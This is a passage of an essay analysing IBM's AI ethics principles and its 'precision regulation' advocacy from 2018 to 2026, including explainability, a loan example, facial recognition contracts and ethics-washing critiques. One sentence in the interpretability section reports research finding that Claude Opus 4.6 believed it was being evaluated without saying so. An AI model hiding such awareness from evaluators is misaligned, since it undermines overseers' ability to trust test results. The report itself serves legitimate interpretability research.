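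The alternative is interpretability research, which aims to look inside the model. Anthropic's team long hoped to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that the team now prioritises safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models. A complete account of the mechanisms has also proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues wrote in December 2025, described a similar move at Google DeepMind away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

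Researchers have had more success translating parts of a model's internal state into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with the list of numbers that represents a language model's state at some point in its processing. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a text description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together so that the rebuilt numbers match the originals. If the match is close, the description has probably captured much of what the numbers represented.

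The method helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful to what the model is doing, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Such checks matter because several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*). The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

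Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If it is right, it removes a major obstacle, but knowing what most neurons respond to does not by itself explain why thousands of them together produced a particular answer.

Whether a language model can meet IBM's "must be explainable" requirement depends on which of de Laat's meanings is used. If an explanation only has to identify what would have changed the answer, a bank can partly provide one by running the same application many times with and without the applicant's postcode. This works on any model, though it will miss influences that nobody thought to test. If an explanation has to show how the model arrived at its answer, current methods can only provide an approximation.

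A short list of rules can meet even the stricter standard. Since IBM demanded explanations only for important decisions, a bank could comply by using readable rules to decide on the loan and a language model to draft the letter. A strict reading of the 2018 principle would therefore keep today's language models out of many decisions companies might want to use them for. IBM did not draw that conclusion in 2018, and the conclusion is easier to avoid under its 2026 wording, that AI systems "should" be designed to provide explanations.

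## From principles to precision regulation

In 2018 IBM mainly told technology companies how to behave, but by January 2020 it was also telling governments what to expect of those companies. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote in IBM's paper that principles were admirable, but that it was "past time to move from principles to policy".

### What the Policy Lab proposed

Hagemann and Leclerc built their framework on three "pillars": accountability, transparency, and fairness and security. Under these they listed five "policy imperatives" for companies:

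1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official who answers for the company's internal rules.
2. Assess each system's potential for harm. For high-risk uses, make the assessment detailed, document it, and keep it in a form that others can audit.
3. Disclose the purpose of an AI system to the consumers and businesses that deal with it.
4. Make sure that a system whose output could significantly affect someone can explain "how and why" it reached its conclusion.
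5. Test for bias, robustness and security before releasing a system and, for many uses, again afterwards.

How much a company must do under each heading depends on its role and the risk. A provider supplies research, tools or interfaces, while an owner trains, runs or controls the model in commercial use. One organisation can be both. The risk depends on how much harm the intended use could cause, how much of the process is automated, and whether users rely heavily on the system.

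### A refused loan

Suppose a vendor sells a bank the tools for a credit model. The bank trains the model on its own past loans, and the software then refuses an applicant without a loan officer looking at her file. The vendor is a provider and the bank is an owner. This use is surely high-risk, because a refusal can do real harm, nobody at the bank takes part in the decision, and the bank relies entirely on the software.

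Hagemann and Leclerc assigned only some of the duties to a particular role, so the division below is partly an interpretation.

| Imperative | Vendor (provider) | Bank (owner) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics official | Appoints one | Appoints one |
| Risk assessment | Assesses lending as a use of its tools and keeps records | Assesses its own use of the model and keeps records |
| Disclosure | Makes the purpose of its tools clear to the bank | Tells the applicant that it uses AI to decide on loans |
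| Explanation | Supplies tools that can produce reasons | Gives the applicant the reasons, with information about confidence and errors |
| Bias testing | Tests before the sale | Tests before and during use, and obeys anti-discrimination law |

The applicant deals almost entirely with the bank, so the vendor's duties help her only indirectly, by enabling the bank to explain its decision. She would learn why her application was refused, which is very useful, but the paper includes no right to correct her data, ask a person to review the refusal or claim compensation.

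The roles are less clear if the vendor itself trains the model on records from many banks. Training is one of the owner's activities, so the vendor would apparently become an owner alongside the bank that runs the model. Hagemann and Leclerc allowed for overlapping roles but did not say which owner must answer the applicant.

The bank might also add a loan officer who approves or rejects each recommendation, which would reduce the automation and could lower the risk rating. But if the officer nearly always accepts the recommendation, the bank still relies heavily on the software. Counting reliance separately was sensible because otherwise a bank could avoid the stricter duties by having someone approve recommendations as a formality.

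### How much came from the 2018 principles

Hagemann and Leclerc cited the 2018 principles once, for transparency and explainability. The third and fourth imperatives clearly derive from that principle, with changes. In 2018 IBM demanded explanations for "important decisions". The 2020 test, "potentially significant implications for individuals", is still vague, but it is at least based on the effect on people.

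IBM narrowed the disclosure duty between 2018 and 2020. In 2018 it wanted companies to be clear about who trained their systems and on what data. In 2020 it focused on disclosing the system's purpose, and expected companies to keep records of their training data but not necessarily publish them. American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks* describes the 2020 proposal as asking providers to disclose data sources and training methods, which is closer to the 2018 principles than to IBM's 2020 paper.

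The paper does not draw a link to the other two principles, so any connection is an inference. The augmentation principle may explain why the paper treats automation and human involvement as risk factors. If so, the principle's role changed. In 2018 IBM presented augmentation as the purpose of AI, but in 2020 it accepted systems that replaced human judgment, although they might face stricter rules.

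The link to ownership is even weaker. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that disclosure would not require companies to reveal source code, trade secrets or other intellectual property. This limit resembles the 2018 promise to respect clients' intellectual property, but in the loan example it mostly protects the vendor. None of the five imperatives concerns who owns the bank's records or the insights drawn from them.

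### How binding the plan was

Hagemann and Leclerc called for regulation but left much of it voluntary. They argued that governments could encourage good bias testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Companies would instead follow agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. Governments would ask standards bodies such as NIST in the US or CENELEC in Europe to bring interested groups together to develop these.

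To encourage companies to join, governments might offer a "safe harbor" that reduces legal liability for those that certify they follow the standards. This could leave the loan applicant worse off, because if she sued over a faulty model, the bank might use its certificate as a defense. Hagemann and Leclerc insisted that what anti-discrimination law prohibits should remain prohibited when software is involved, but they did not say which claims the safe harbor would cover.

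IBM's press release was somewhat firmer than the paper. For higher-risk uses, IBM proposed "co-regulation", in which companies run the tests and government makes spot checks. The paper uses the word "co-regulatory" only for standards bodies and does not mention spot checks. Neither document names a regulator to carry out the checks or a penalty for failing one.

*The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) reported that IBM wanted rules stricter than industry alone might produce but milder than governments might impose. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said that if companies refused or waited, governments would probably react to some incident with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". He added that complying with standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's liability. IBM's proposal could serve the company's interests and still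 be good policy, but Padilla's remarks explain why it emphasized standards and incentives so heavily.

IBM supported its case with the Morning Consult poll it had sponsored. Besides the preference for "precision regulation", the poll found that 74 percent of Americans and 85 percent of Europeans agreed that AI should be transparent and explainable. Neither the paper nor the press release gives the sample size, the countries surveyed or the wording of the questions, so the figures deserve little weight.

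Even taken at face value, the survey results do not all favour IBM's plan. About 60 percent of Americans supported AI regulation in general, but two-thirds supported "regulations such as" risk assessments, bias testing before release and notice that a company uses AI in its decisions. People apparently liked the specific rules better than the general idea, yet IBM was arguing that bias testing needed no new AI-specific requirements.

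### Facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, Krishna wrote to members of Congress that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. He said the company would not condone any technology used for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights, or for purposes "not consistent with our values and Principles of Trust and Transparency". *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter in full.

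This made the principles a limit on what customers could do with technology. They are poorly suited to that, because none of the three forbids any particular use. Google's AI principles, as de Laat summarises them, did rule out using AI for illegitimate surveillance. Krishna had to name the forbidden uses himself, and the reference to the principles added little to his list.

IBM also had practical reasons to leave the business. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) cites 2018 research in which IBM's system had an error rate of 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. According to the commentary published with the letter, IBM's position was both moral and practical, since the company would also avoid lawsuits and boycotts.

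The withdrawal was narrower than the headlines suggested. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites a report that IBM would keep supporting existing clients. Within months, IBM had a £7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a platform that would let police search law enforcement databases and look for biometric matches, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

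Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM had agreed to a larger contract in 2023, worth £54.7 million, to build a national biometrics platform for the Home Office. The project was to start with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration, and finally provide it to law enforcement. Officials would be able to compare one person's photograph with many stored images. In September 2020 IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

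IBM denied any conflict with its pledge. A spokesman told Wilding that the platform was not general purpose, helped police and immigration services identify suspects, and could not take in the video typically needed to scan a crowd. A researcher at Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many matching was compatible with human rights law.

IBM's defence fits the wording of the letter, which did not rule out custom systems, but it is much harder to reconcile with the company's warning three months later. A face-matching system can assist human officers, leave the data with the client and come with full documentation. It would then arguably satisfy all three principles, so they could not settle the matter.

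IBM has continued to work on biometrics in Britain. The government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025), lists a contract worth about £5.8 million before tax for IBM to maintain a "Biometric System" until March 2028. The description does not specify whether the system uses faces, fingerprints or something else, so the contract is not evidence of a further breach.

### IBM's position since 2023

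In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023) cites IBM's principles for the view that AI should "augment, not replace, human expertise and judgement", and the 2020 paper in support of precision regulation. Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for the two products differ because people use them differently.

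Her plan was firmer than the 2020 paper in some ways. It called for Congress to require companies to carry out impact assessments for higher-risk uses, and developers to disclose technical information about their models and the data used to train them. She named decisions on credit, housing and employment as examples of uses with a greater impact than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

But the list no longer included "Explain your AI". Under Montgomery's four headings, the loan applicant would learn that she was dealing with an AI system and whether she could speak to a person. The bank would have to show how its model performed in bias tests, but would not have to tell her why the model had refused her. Montgomery did not give a reason for the omission. It may reflect the difficulty of explaining the large language models that had prompted the hearing.

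Those models also led to the best objection to IBM's approach. American Banker reported that Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that looking at uses would be enough, pointing out that one general-purpose system can tell a joke or help someone run an election misinformation scheme. Montgomery's wrench is a good comparison for a credit model, which has one main use, but a weaker one for a model whose developer cannot list its uses in advance, because a flaw in the model can spread to all of them. Rules for developers could deal with the flaw once, in the model itself. IBM answered that regulating the model apart from its application would arbitrarily hold back innovation.

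Montgomery also disagreed with Altman's support for a new federal agency to oversee AI. She initially said she did not think one was necessary, but gave ground when another senator pressed her. Her written answers that June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), asked for a federal law that would override similar state laws. She wanted it enforced through existing agencies "rather than through a private right of action", and saw no need for a new liability framework. The loan applicant could therefore complain to an agency but could not sue the bank under the new law, though her rights under older laws might still help.

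By February 2025 IBM was asking for weaker requirements. Its filing on the Trump administration's AI plan, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), listed "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)" among possible controls for high-risk uses. Less than two years earlier Montgomery, who also signed this filing, had wanted Congress to make impact assessments compulsory. Krishna had written in his 2020 letter that bias testing in law enforcement should be "audited and reported", but did not specify by whom.

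IBM still supported rules under which people would know when they were dealing with AI and what data had trained it. It also still wanted regulation to apply to uses of AI and to give different duties to developers and deployers, whom it had earlier called providers and owners. But it did not mention the 2018 principles or use the phrase "precision regulation".

One request in the filing is hard to reconcile with the principle that data belongs to its creator. IBM urged the administration to oppose efforts abroad to undermine "flexible and reasonable" intellectual property rules for AI training, such as fair use. That would help developers who train on writers' and artists' work without permission. Montgomery's 2023 answers were more balanced. She said that more needed to be done to protect creators and pointed to licensing, but noted that some uses might be lawful anyway.

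Later statements have continued in this direction. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna called for federal legislation and regretted the failure of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. When reporters asked what the federal rules should contain, he pointed to existing laws on fraud and consumer protection. In *Clarity Is the New Source of Power in AI*, Dhar (2026), who runs IBM's consulting business in the Americas, praised a White House policy framework for getting one principle right: "regulate the risk, not the algorithm". Dhar did not cite the 2018 principles either.

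Krishna told Fox Business in May 2026 that he wanted a "Goldilocks middle" between too many rules and too few (*IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*). In November he described Europe as the only place with rules so strict that companies struggle to innovate, according to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026). Yet the EU's AI Act has special provisions for high-risk uses, much as IBM had recommended in 2020. IBM and the EU seem to agree that rules should grow stricter with risk but disagree about how strict they should become, which the phrase "precision regulation" leaves open.

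### Ethics washing and regulatory capture

Early press coverage noted IBM's stake in the outcome but did not emphasize it. CIO Dive wrote that technology giants had a "vested interest" in shaping the rules, and that vendors would gain if the public came to see AI as beneficial. Brody and Carville added that leading the debate gave IBM a chance to look like a technological leader again after its sales had shrunk for five quarters in a row.

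De Laat examined a harsher charge, "ethics washing", which means trying to look ethical for selfish reasons, often to prevent regulation. He searched for what 24 AI companies had published about putting their principles into practice. Fourteen had announced no concrete steps in their internal governance. IBM, Google and Microsoft stood out for their training materials and free software, and de Laat concluded that the charge of "mere" ethics washing did not apply to them. He considered IBM's tools for detecting and reducing bias more developed than Google's and Microsoft's, but its security and privacy tools less developed.

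He also argued that the companies' ethical work had not delayed regulation. Many companies began publishing principles in early 2018, and by the middle of that year some of the biggest were publicly saying they would cooperate with regulators. This is reasonable evidence that principles did not stop regulation altogether, but weaker evidence that they did not soften it, since few AI laws existed when he wrote.

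De Laat based his verdict on IBM mainly on its software, which anyone can inspect. For IBM's internal governance he had only the company's own publications, which described procedures but not results. He could not tell whether IBM's ethics board had ever stopped or changed a project, and wrote that finding out would require independent access to the firms. Montgomery later told the Senate that the board had been central to IBM's decision to give up general-purpose facial recognition, but this concrete example also comes from IBM. De Laat attributed the industry's retreat from facial recognition mainly to years of pressure from groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

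He was more wary of the companies' role in making law. He described IBM's plan as "hybrid" regulation, in which governments and markets set the rules together, and saw its reliance on standards bodies as one of the efforts to soften "hard" regulation. Companies presented risk-based rules as the sensible middle course between doing nothing and banning a technology. He saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. In his clearest example, a state senator who worked for Microsoft wrote Washington State's law on facial recognition.

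De Laat cites other critics who made a similar complaint about the expert group that advised the EU on AI ethics. They argued that corporate interests had too much influence on the group and had kept bans on autonomous weapons and social scoring out of its 2019 guidelines. Brody and Carville say IBM advised a European committee of this kind, but neither account links IBM to the removal of the bans.

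Precision regulation may also suit IBM because the company sells AI to organisations that then use it on other people, so rules about use fall mostly on its clients. In the loan example, the bank has to explain the refusal, monitor the model and answer for any discrimination. This is partly fair, since the bank knows its applicants and chooses how to use the software. But a vendor with many clients may be the only one able to notice that the same fault affects all of them, and IBM's plan gives vendors few duties after the sale.

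De Laat proposed that companies should promise to accept any invitation from regulators to account for their AI, and submit to public audits, to show that they meant what they had said. He doubted this would happen soon, because many companies still treated the details of their algorithms as trade secrets. In its 2025 filing, IBM asked that federal legislation "refrain from mandating third-party AI audits".
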